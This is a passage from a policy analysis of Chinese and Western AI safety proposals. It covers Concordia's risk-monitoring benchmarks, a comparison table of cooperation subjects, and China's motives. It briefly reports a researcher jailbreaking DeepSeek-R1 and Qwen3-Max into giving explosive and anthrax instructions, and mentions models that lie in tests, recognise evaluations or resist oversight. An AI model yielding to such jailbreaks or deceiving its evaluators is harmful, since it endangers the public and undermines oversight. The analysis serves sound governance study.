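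Suppose a laboratory in Beijing teaches a model to check each step of its reasoning, and the share of tests in which it misleads its user falls from 8% to 2%. The same checking would help the model detect when a cyberattack it is attempting has gone wrong and try another approach. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests in early 2026, models attacking simulated networks rarely corrected their errors, so this safety method would remove one of the weaknesses that limited their attacks.

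Such a discovery weakens the case for both public funding and sharing. A company can sell a more reliable model, so it has a commercial reason to develop the method without help. It also has a reason to keep the method secret, as does a government that worries about a rival's hackers. The economic argument is strongest for work that doesn't help sell a product, such as writing incident procedures or checking other people's tests.

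A discovery that reveals a vulnerability raises a different problem, because knowledge is non-rivalrous for attackers too. If testers in Singapore published a prompt that made 12 leading models explain how to produce a nerve agent, all 12 developers could work on a fix, but any criminal who read the paper could use the prompt.

Here the testers would do better to tell the developers privately, wait for repairs and then publish a general description of the weakness. Blomquist and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using trusted intermediaries or "selective disclosure protocols" to share the main lessons while protecting technical details. Finding an intermediary that rivals trust is hard. An American company might hesitate to give an unpatched flaw to an organisation in Beijing, however honest its staff, in case the authorities asked for it, and a Chinese company could have the same worry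 about one in London.

Safety as a whole may be a public good even though many of the tools for achieving it are not. Blomquist and colleagues make roughly this distinction. Countries that accept the distinction could agree to share test methods, overall results and incident procedures by default, and decide case by case whether to share anything that makes a model stronger or easier to attack.

### Testing models from 15 developers

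Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform puts the easier part of this into practice by publishing test results for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and other leading developers in several countries. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of the first quarterly report, calls the platform the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

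Some tests measure what a model can do and produce a Capability Score, while others measure how well its safeguards hold and produce a Safety Score. A Risk Index shows how dangerous the model appears to be in each area. The table lists a selection of the tests.

| Test | What it measures | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| CyBench | Solving hacking puzzles | Best score rose from 25 to 40 |
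| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software flaws | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Four models did better than human experts |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of requests; 35% refused less than a fifth |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | 30% of models refused more than four-fifths; 25% refused less than two-fifths |
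| StrongReject | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

Models that reason before answering were much more capable than the others but about equally safe. This supports the complaint behind Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI-45° Law that safety is lagging. Open-weight and closed models had broadly similar scores, although the best models were mostly closed.

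A single risk index depends heavily on how its makers combine the capability and safety scores. Suppose one model scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety, and another scores 50 and 60. If risk is capability minus safety, the two are equally risky. If risk is capability multiplied by the safety shortfall (100 minus the safety score), the second model is two and a half times as risky. Concordia may use neither formula, but the example shows why a government should look at both scores before acting on an index.

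Results also depend on the choice of questions. On another biology test, SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful requests, compared with 15% on SOSBench-Bio. A minister who saw only the SciKnowEval figure would have a much better opinion of the industry's safeguards.

In its first report, Concordia found that the highest Risk Index recorded so far had risen over the year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. This figure can never fall, because it tracks the riskiest model to date, and it rises if one developer releases a model with a record-high risk, even if the other 14 improve theirs. The trends for individual developers are more informative. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at a low level of risk, while those from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier and then improved in every area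 except loss of control, where Concordia reported no such pattern.

#### Version 2.0

In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that a threshold had been crossed. These results came from version 2.0 of the platform, launched in Shanghai on 19 July.

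A large rise is plausible, since models became much better at hacking during the year. But a new version of a platform may also use new tests or a new formula, and either could change the indices even if the models stayed the same. Testing the 2025 models on version 2.0 would separate the two explanations. If their scores barely change, the rise comes from the newer models.

The crossed threshold also shows which part of Tse's Seoul plan is still missing. His second request was roughly for a public warning of this kind. His third was for agreed responses to such a warning, but Concordia has no power to make developers in San Francisco or Hangzhou respond.

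#### Limits of the method

Like other safety tests, these can mislead if a model has seen the questions during training or recognises that it is being tested. Concordia reasonably treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, but a model that lies in an interview-style test is far from one that copies itself to another computer. A safety score for an open-weight model no longer applies once somebody has removed its safeguards.

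All the results also come from one organisation. If a foreign safety institute repeated some of the tests, the two organisations would form a small version of the network Tse asked for.

### Does Concordia make China look too safe?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks foreign scientists have been too impressed by China's AI policies. In late 2025, after an article in *Nature* urged other countries to join China's proposed AI organisation, he named Concordia among the "well-connected groups" that amplify Chinese regulations and promises. He wanted readers to judge China by how its models behave.

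For his own evidence, he and his colleagues used a simple, well-known jailbreak to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making illegal drugs, explosives and anthrax in about five minutes. He wrote that OpenAI had blocked this trick long ago and closed the team's accounts after a single attempt. He also found a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

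Concordia's test results are the closest thing to a reply to him, and they mostly support his argument. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 against the 31 kinds of jailbreak, so no Chinese family did. Biological risk from Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. These results are better evidence than a few successful jailbreaks, which show that a safeguard can fail but not how often. But they also make the contrast between the two countries less clear, since Google's models also failed to score consistently above 80, and xAI's Grok had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk.

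Concordia has also been fairly frank about Chinese policy. It questioned the Action Plan's practical impact and wrote in its 2025 conference recap that the details of the proposed cooperation organisation were vague. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported CAICT's finding that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Another issue observed that talks on AI in APEC, the Pacific Rim group that China chaired in 2026, seemed to focus more on development than safety.

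So Colville's complaint about amplification is stronger than the charge that Concordia hides China's failings, which is hard to sustain and which he doesn't quite make. An organisation that reports every new Chinese standard, pledge and research paper can give readers the impression of great activity, even if each report is accurate. Fifteen papers a month is good evidence that Chinese scientists are interested in frontier safety, but weak evidence that Chinese companies use the research.

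Colville's other concern, political control, lies outside the four areas of risk that Concordia's platform covers, so a politically controlled model could still get an excellent score. In July 2025, for example, the China Media Project asked Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and praised the government's cultural work instead.

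Leaving censorship out of the tests makes it easier for Chinese and foreign testers to accept the same results. But a country choosing a chatbot for its schools would also need to know about censorship, and would have to find or run a separate test for it.

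## Where Chinese and Western lists agree and differ

A Chinese proposal has better prospects if someone abroad already wants the same thing. Western researchers and AI safety institutes have published their own lists, and scientists from both sides wrote a joint one in Singapore. The Chinese and Western documents agree most on testing AI models and setting standards. Three Chinese documents and one Western paper also propose common danger thresholds, and one document on each side includes a concrete request on incident reporting. But the Chinese documents rarely discuss how countries would check that others comply with an agreement, and the Western ones include very little for poorer countries.

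### What a country can share with a rival

Some safety research is riskier to share than the rest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines how four kinds of work, already begun or proposed, might backfire on a government that distrusts its partner. The work might make the most advanced AI more powerful, help the rival catch up, or reveal secrets about other technology. It might also give the partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions.

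Bucknall and colleagues favoured verification mechanisms and shared protocols. A verification mechanism lets one party check another's claim, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. This usually reveals less than an evaluation, which tests what a model can do. They compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

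Verification still carries risks. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see how the building is guarded, and a partner who helps write the checking software could include a hidden way to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such software in the open and paying outsiders to find its flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. Bucknall and colleagues consider them fairly safe because they mostly record what all sides already know. The main danger is that a government or company will shape the rules to suit its own industry.

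The other two areas, evaluations and shared infrastructure, looked harder. Testers often try to get the best possible performance from a model, and the techniques they use can also improve it. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A shared computing cluster is riskier still, because a partner could use it to build something harmful. The paper doesn't advise against either area, but suggests that rivals start with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model makes biased statements.

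The method weighs the risks of cooperation but not the benefits, a limit the paper acknowledges. A protocol that records common knowledge is safe to share partly because nobody learns much from it. A government that used the ranking to set priorities might therefore end up with well-written procedures but be no better at judging whether a new model is dangerous.

### Common ground on paper

A second approach is to read what both governments have already published. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, analysed over 40 policy and company documents from the two countries. They looked for topics on which the two sides had significant common ground, then set aside any that were too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes. This left four recommendations:

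- The governments should discuss national security in official talks, including how to test for dangerous capabilities and keep them from non-state groups.
- Governments and companies should explore standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail).
- Industry groups should talk to Chinese companies, particularly about tracing where pictures and text come from.
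- Scholars and former officials should use unofficial talks for newer ideas on safety.

Clare, Lu and colleagues (2025) covered the same topic in a conference paper. They chose 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and compared them using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The paper has the same eight authors as the Oxford report and makes the same recommendations, so the two are best treated as one study.

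The comparison covers 30 Chinese documents but only 14 American ones, so a subject may be missing from the American documents because there are fewer of them. If one document in 20 mentioned a subject in either country, the subject would have about a 79% chance of appearing in at least one of the Chinese documents, but only a 51% chance of appearing in at least one of the American ones.

The Oxford report's timing matters more. It came out on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, so it could not cover his new administration's policies. It also predates CnAISDA and the Action Plan.

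Countries that agree on topics may still disagree about where to discuss them. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper on the website of the American laboratory Sandia, found that Chinese and American policy statements differed on the role of bodies such as the United Nations. The Oxford recommendations avoid this dispute by relying on company groups, existing standards bodies and talks between the two countries.

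### What the safety institutes are working on

The international network of AI safety institutes has narrowed its work since it first met in 2024. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is still not among the ten members, which are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

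The members compare their experience of testing and write down what they agree on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight such points. For example, evaluators should state their purpose before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures. The members had not agreed on how much sensitive information to publish, or on how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and software, as well as the model inside it.

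Their first joint guide followed in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It draws a useful distinction between scoring answers and producing them. Evaluators should score every model by the same rules, but they may need to word the questions differently for each one, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than it is.

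The guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, or studies of whether a model actually helps people carry out a harmful task. It also excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. A government could use the guide to measure a model's knowledge of chemistry, but would need other methods to learn whether the model was deceptive or too dangerous to release.

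The network has gone further in its joint tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes how members examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a later exercise that tested AI agents on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that agents will get particular attention in the next round of guidance.

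The network is still a forum of governments with their own interests. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the network's US member, said in February that it would continue to promote US interests there, alongside high standards of measurement (NIST, 2026).

### The joint list from Singapore

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that Chinese and Western scientists wrote together. It grew out of meetings in April 2025 and on 18–19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the second. Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies, and from government institutes and universities.

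Five of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee work at Chinese institutions:

- Brian Tse of Concordia AI
- Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University
- Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory

Three of those four institutions belong to CnAISDA, but everyone took part as an individual, so the list does not commit the association or any government.

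The 2025 edition divided safety research into three areas: risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment includes testing models and setting danger thresholds. Development covers ways to build safer systems, including filtering training data and interpretability research. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves.

The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and attacks that the other work does not prevent. Examples include repairing software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and sharing incident reports. Casper and Mindermann attribute the addition to the growing number of incidents, which showed that prevention alone was not enough. They also give more weight to three developments of the past year: rising misuse, models that can recognise a test or resist oversight, and open-weight models only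 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

The Consensus also calls some work an "area of mutual interest", meaning that competitors would lose little by sharing it. Boeing and Airbus, for instance, compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. For AI, the examples include risk thresholds, incident reports, filters that remove dangerous material from training data, and hardware that could prove a country was keeping an agreement.

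These lists are less independent than they look because some of the same people worked on them. Casper and Mindermann cite the paper by Bucknall and colleagues to support the idea of mutual interest, and Mindermann co-wrote that paper. Yoshua Bengio also co-wrote it, and he sits on the Singapore steering committee. Saad Siddiqui helped lead both the Bucknall paper and the Oxford study, and contributed to the Consensus. When the lists recommend the same thing, one circle of researchers may simply be repeating its view.

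### Ten subjects in nine documents

The table compares one document from each kind of Chinese author with the three Western lists and the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The laboratory's entry is its AI-45° paper, and Concordia's is Tse's speech in Seoul. The network's entry covers its guide, its agreed points and its joint tests.

**R** (concrete request) marks a proposal or existing project in which people in different countries would do or make something specific together, such as a threshold, a test or an alert system. **M** (mention) marks a subject that appears only as a risk, an aim or a task for each country by itself, or too vaguely for anyone to start work. A dash means the subject is absent from the document's proposals.

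| Subject | Action Plan | CnAISDA | Xiao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tse | Bucknall and colleagues | Siddiqui and colleagues | Institute network | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | R | R | R | M | R | R | R | R | R |
| Red lines | – | R | M | R | R | R | – | – | R |
| Incident reporting | M | – | R | – | M | R | – | – | R |
| Biological and cyber misuse | M | M | R | M | R | M | M | R | R |
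| Alignment and interpretability | M | – | – | M | – | M | – | – | R |
| Standards | R | M | R | – | – | R | R | R | R |
| Capacity-building | R | R | – | – | M | M | – | – | M |
| Open source and data | R | M | – | – | – | M | – | M | R |
| Verification of agreements | – | – | – | – | – | R | – | – | R |
| Protection of model weights | – | M | – | – | – | R | M | – | M |

Some marks needed further rules. A general reference to misuse counts as a mention in the fourth row. Covering half of a combined subject is enough for an R, so the network gets one for testing agents on cybersecurity, even without joint work on biology. Its guide to good practice counts as a standard. A specific research task in the Singapore Consensus counts as a request because the whole document is a shared agenda.

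On five of the ten subjects, at least one Chinese document and at least one Western list contain a concrete request. Those subjects are evaluation, red lines, incident reporting, misuse and standards. Only Chinese documents contain concrete requests on capacity-building and on open source and data, while only Western lists contain them on verification and on model weights. Neither side has a concrete request on alignment and interpretability, although the Singapore Consensus does.

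The five Chinese documents contain 15 concrete requests, and 12 of them share a subject with one on a Western list. Nine of the 11 Western requests have a Chinese counterpart. The Singapore Consensus covers every subject of the concrete Chinese requests except capacity-building, and every subject of the Western ones except the protection of model weights.

Another reader might mark some entries differently. If the Action Plan's call to share threat information counted as a request, there would still be five shared subjects. If the network's cybersecurity test counted only as a mention, there would be four, because no other Western list contains a concrete request on misuse.

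### The strongest matches

The Chinese and Western lists agree most clearly on evaluation. Four of the five Chinese documents and all three Western lists include international cooperation on it. Although evaluation has the most support, it does not carry the fewest risks, since Bucknall and colleagues found it to be one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on.

Part of it is fairly safe, though, because rivals could work on whether a test is reliable without sharing tricks for making a model more capable. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model saw 30 of them during training. If it gets those 30 right from memory and half of the other 70, it scores 65, when it would have scored about 50 without having seen any. To check for this, an American and a Chinese laboratory could each run its own unpublished questions on the same open-weight model. A sharp drop from the public test to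 the private ones would suggest that the public score was inflated. Neither laboratory would have to hand over its questions or a model of its own.

China can begin without joining the network. The guide is public, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used Inspect, one of the programs the guide recommends for finding tests. But outsiders miss the chance to influence the next guide. To get that chance, Chinese testers would need an invitation or a separate meeting, such as the working group Xiao has proposed.

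The requests on incidents complement each other. Xiao wants China and the United States to set up contact points and notify each other of serious incidents. Bucknall and colleagues want a common definition of an incident, and rules on what information to share and with whom. Officials would need the definition to know what to report and the contact points to know whom to tell.

Many scientists support red lines. CnAISDA, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tse all call for agreed limits, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could work out when a model's risk becomes unacceptable and what should happen next. The Singapore Consensus calls for limits defined clearly enough to test. But much of this agreement goes back to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Bengio, Yao and others have been writing joint statements for years. Neither the network of government institutes nor the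 Oxford recommendations include red lines, so Chinese scientists may find it easier to persuade Western scientists than Western officials.

On misuse, the closest match is between Xiao's proposal and the Oxford study by Siddiqui and colleagues. Both aim to keep dangerous capabilities away from groups outside government. They suggest different measures, but the two governments could adopt both at once. Xiao would protect certain infrastructure from attack, while Siddiqui and colleagues would have the governments discuss how to test models and stop such groups from obtaining them.

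### What each side leaves out

None of the five Chinese documents proposes work on verifying that countries are keeping an agreement, which Bucknall and colleagues thought especially suitable for rivals to cooperate on. Chinese scientists do not necessarily oppose such work. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Western and Chinese academics discussed verification as a possible area for cooperation at a meeting in Venice, and Fu Ying and Andrew Yao later signed a call for red lines that others can verify. Many of the individuals who signed such joint statements work at the institutions whose lists omit verification.

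This gap could become serious if talks succeed. A promise to pause training a dangerous model would do little good if the other side could not verify that it had stopped. Casper and Mindermann suggest research on hardware that reports how much computing a developer is doing without exposing its commercial secrets. Inspections and other checks could supplement the hardware in case someone tampered with the chips.

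Protecting model weights gets even less attention. Only Bucknall and colleagues make a concrete request, for shared standards on securing weights. Each developer would keep its own defences secret, and inspectors would check them without seeing the weights, much as nuclear inspectors check safeguards. CnAISDA calls for curbing the spread of dangerous models, a related goal, but doesn't explain how.

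Helping a rival guard its technology has a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries were safer if nobody could set off the other's weapons by accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. China and the United States would similarly both benefit if criminals could not steal a powerful hacking model from either.

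The Western lists are weakest on capacity-building. The Action Plan and CnAISDA offer platforms that would help developing countries test AI, while Bucknall and colleagues only mention spreading AI's benefits more widely. The Oxford study is about relations between two large powers, so it barely covers poorer countries. The network does include Kenya, which took part in the joint test of safety rules in different languages. The two programmes are not connected, but Kenyan testers could use both if China shared data in African languages and the network shared its method.

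Both the Chinese and the Western lists have gaps on alignment and interpretability. The Action Plan calls for more interpretable AI but leaves the research to each country, and Shanghai AI Laboratory sets out a research programme without naming foreign partners. On the Western side, Bucknall and colleagues warn that better alignment can also make a model more useful. The Singapore Consensus does list specific problems, such as how to tell whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, but it describes the practical value of more ambitious interpretability research as uncertain.

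Chinese and American scientists already work together on AI safety without their governments asking them to. Since 2017, American researchers in the field have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign authors. Some joint work on alignment will therefore probably continue without an official programme, as long as neither government discourages it.

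### Where the same word means different things

Two documents can both have an R in the same row and still call for different things. For example, both the network and Chinese institutions test models and publish scores, but the network's guide mostly covers capability, while many Chinese tests check whether a model refuses forbidden requests. A score of 90% on dangerous chemicals would be worrying on a capability test but reassuring on a refusal test.

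Proposals to cooperate on evaluation also differ in how the partners relate to each other. In the Action Plan, leading AI countries would help developing ones to recognise safety assessments. Xiao proposes that experts from two rival powers compare methods as equals. The network's members also compare methods, but as partners who already share much of their work. If a Chinese test contains a mistake, an American laboratory that repeats the test is likely to find it, while a developing country that only accepts the result is not.

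The lists differ more on open source and data. The Action Plan proposes that countries share more software and build datasets together so that more people can develop AI. The Singapore Consensus deals mainly with what happens after a developer publishes a powerful model. It calls for tests of what criminals could do by retraining the model, and for shared filters that keep instructions for weapons out of the training data. These proposals are compatible, since countries could build a medical dataset together and filter it before use, but a joint declaration on "open data" might commit them to only one of these steps.

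"Verification" has at least three meanings. For Bucknall and colleagues, it includes checking whether a country has kept its commitments. Casper and Mindermann define it as showing that a system meets its specification, the usual sense in engineering. When CAICT promised to verify Chinese companies' safety commitments, it meant checking those companies. Participants in a dialogue on verification could therefore talk for a long time before noticing that they were variously discussing treaties, software and company promises.

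"Red lines" can mean two kinds of limits. Tse and Shanghai AI Laboratory want limits on what an AI system may do, such as a ban on copying itself without permission. Xiao's "negative lists" would limit what governments may do with AI. An AI agent that attacked a power station by mistake would cross the first kind of line, while a government that ordered the attack would cross the second. A lasting agreement would probably need both kinds, but scientists can test only the limits on AI systems.

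### How far the choice of documents decides the result

The total of five shared subjects depends heavily on which documents the table includes. If the Action Plan were the only Chinese document, only evaluation and standards would remain. Xiao's article alone would give four. Removing the paper by Bucknall and colleagues would reduce the total to three, because no other Western list makes a concrete request on red lines or incidents.

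The lists differ partly because the documents have different purposes. The Action Plan had to be acceptable to every government and cover everything from farming to energy. Twenty-two researchers could propose detailed standards for protecting model weights because their paper committed nobody to anything. The network can publish only what ten members accept, which helps explain why its first guide is so technical. The Singapore Consensus excludes policy research by design, so the absence of training for officials in Laos is not evidence of opposition to it.

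The table also treats every kind of cooperation alike. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue the same goal separately (such as two governments adopting the same incident form), from collaboration, in which they do the work together (such as two laboratories jointly testing a model). The table marks both with an R, although collaboration needs far more trust.

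Xiao's article and the Oxford recommendations are the fairest pair to compare, since both are scholars' suggestions for talks between China and the United States. Both recommend testing advanced models, setting common standards and keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups. Both also address tracing AI-generated content, which has no row in the table. Xiao wants compatible tools for it, and Siddiqui and colleagues want Chinese companies to join industry talks on it. Xiao adds the emergency contacts, which suits an article written 20 months after the Oxford recommendations, when official talks were about to resume.

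## Why Chinese proposals stress development, standards and capacity-building

Chinese and American scholars who write about talks between their two governments make largely the same recommendations. Chinese proposals addressed to all countries focus more on development. Eight of the Action Plan's 13 points are about developing and using AI, and only one is mainly about safety. This difference has at least four possible explanations, each of which leads to different expectations about the proposals.

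| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| China wants developing countries' support at the United Nations | Most of the aid in texts for the UN and poorer countries, close to requests for diplomatic backing | Equally generous aid in texts for American readers |
| China wants markets and users for its technology | Aid in the form of Chinese models, computers and services | Aid that works just as well with anyone's products |
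| Chinese officials regard development and safety as one policy | The same pairing in texts for Chinese readers | Domestic texts that keep the two apart |
| The authors think countries that can't test AI are a danger in themselves | Money for testing and incident response first | Aid that spreads AI without any testing |

### Votes at the United Nations

Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, and few of its 193 members build frontier AI. Governments put capacity-building first in the UN's consultations, so a Chinese diplomat who leads with aid offers most of them something they already want. Johanna Costigan wrote in the DigiChina forum that policymakers in Washington tend to dismiss Xi's talk of protecting other cultures, but "they are not the target audience". The state website China.org.cn was blunter in the title of its commentary on WAICO's founding, *Why China's AI vision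 is winning the Global South* (2026).

In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) quotes a cooperation plan for 2025–27 in which African governments endorse the one-China principle and offer China support on its "core interests". This comes close to an explicit exchange, but the wording is routine in Chinese diplomacy, so it is weak evidence that the governments gave their support in return for AI aid.

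It is also unclear why China would need the votes, since the General Assembly adopted China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building without a vote. The support may be more useful to China in opposing American export controls, since the resolution calls for an open, non-discriminatory business environment.

Aid does not guarantee exclusive loyalty. Kazakhstan helped to found WAICO in July 2026, three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure supply chains for chips and AI.

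### Markets for Chinese technology

Chinese state media are open about the commercial motive. Global Times' *Why is China's posture on AI co-op gaining global appeal?* (2026) describes AI cooperation as a "new growth driver", and gives as an example a Dubai business forum due to meet in Shenzhen that October. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as a once-in-a-generation opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, because America offers few cheap, open alternatives. Yaqiu Wang cites a Chinese newspaper's report that Chinese models accounted for over half of the world's token use in February 2026, the first month in which they had done so. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.)

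The form of the aid fits this explanation well. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI policy experts at a closed meeting in July suggested China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomatic promises. A free model earns its developer nothing directly, and a company in Nairobi can run it on an American cloud. But three Fudan University researchers expect that the software tools and cloud services behind Chinese models may spread with them (*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026).

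Audrye Wong (2026) argues in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country strengthens its technological position by setting standards instead of following them.

The commercial explanation can be stretched to cover safety proposals as well as aid. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks Chinese leaders now have more reason to show that they share foreign worries about safety, particularly in markets that matter to the competition with American companies. If both aid and safety are marketing, it is hard to imagine a proposal that would contradict the explanation. The motive is also not unusual. The US government has announced plans to send "Tech Corps" volunteers abroad to promote American models.

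### One policy at home and abroad

The emphasis on development remains strong in texts for Chinese readers, so it isn't meant only for foreigners. In July 2026 Xi warned of a "new historical injustice" in AI. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) said the phrase draws on a long-standing domestic story about how countries suffer when they miss a technological revolution. For officials who grew up with that story, falling behind is itself a danger. This view also helps explain why the national safety framework lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety.

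Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six categories of AI risk in a Chinese cybersecurity magazine in September 2026. According to Lee (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, he began with risks to political security, such as hostile forces using fake videos of senior leaders to cause unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slower development. Lee reads him as treating security as what allows development to continue.

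The two aims can still conflict. The Tech Policy Press commentary *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that the Chinese government recognises the tension but "insists on having both anyway".

Chinese agencies also have different priorities. Lee writes that the state security ministry and the internet regulator prioritize control, while the NDRC and the industry ministry prioritize speed, though she warns that the division is imperfect. The government wants the use of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and the NDRC is one of the agencies responsible for meeting those targets. Consistent with this division, the NDRC's plan for foreign countries concentrates on getting AI into use and leaves out testing, while a committee close to the internet regulator wrote the catalogue of risks.

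### Countries without testers

The fourth and most charitable explanation is that helping other countries build the capacity to test models makes AI safer. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that if developers misjudge a model's dangers and publish it anyway, people anywhere can adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design. A country that can't test such a model may not notice the danger until the damage is done, possibly in another country.

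Several Chinese proposals would expand or share the capacity to test AI models. CnAISDA wants to give developing countries testing platforms, and in July 2026 the think tank CAICT launched an initiative at a UN summit in Geneva for organisations worldwide to pool their capacity for evaluating models. Two of Concordia's staff also co-wrote the paper that compares monitoring to a chain with a weakest link.

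But these are mostly proposals from experts and research bodies. Xi's pledges with firm numbers were for training places, application centres and weather warnings. If Beijing were mainly worried about untested AI abroad, Xi would probably have pledged a specific number of testers too.

The four explanations are compatible, and a single training course could serve all four purposes. The habit of treating development and safety as one policy probably best explains the overall emphasis, because it appears even where there is no foreign audience to win over. The search for votes and customers better explains the forms the aid takes.

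### Different readers, different requests

Chinese texts for a global audience differ from those for Americans, with some exceptions. For example, Xi offered aid to developing countries in Shanghai, then called for preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control in Washington two months later. However, he had also raised loss of control in Shanghai.

The Foreign Ministry mentions development even when it discusses cooperation with the United States. When it confirmed the new US–China dialogue in May 2026, it said the two countries should promote AI's "development and governance" for the common welfare of humanity, wording it might also have used at the UN General Assembly. Some scholars raise development in this context too. Cai Cuihong wants the two powers to help poorer countries with computing power and training, and a Tsinghua CISS article on US–China cooperation suggests using AI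 to plan peacekeeping deployments.

This difference in emphasis is probably not a sign of insincerity, at least by itself, because American officials do the same. At the UN meeting in Geneva, a White House adviser emphasised adoption and economic growth, whereas Scott Bessent emphasises dangerous models and non-state actors when he talks about China. Each government tells developing countries about the benefits of AI and discusses the dangers with its rival. This is reasonable, since developing countries such as Kenya are not close to releasing a frontier model.

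Suppose a sincere government would adapt its message to its readers 90% of the time, and an insincere one 95% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident in China's sincerity should then be about 49% confident after seeing it adapt its message. This pattern shows what officials think each audience wants to hear, but it is very weak evidence of what they would do if safety required sacrificing other goals.

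Actions that require Beijing to give something up would be better evidence. For instance, it could hold back a profitable model that failed its tests, or let foreign testers examine one before release. Even then, the motive might be mixed. Participants in the July meeting noticed Chinese companies moving towards staged releases of their models, but attributed this to commercial pressure.

### Chris McGuire on good faith

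Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, takes a much harder view. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he said that China would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety.

McGuire accepts that China and the United States share some interests, such as preventing terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. But he thinks China's leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States, whose lead he put at eight months. He thinks they treat safety talks as a chance to get the technology they need to catch up.

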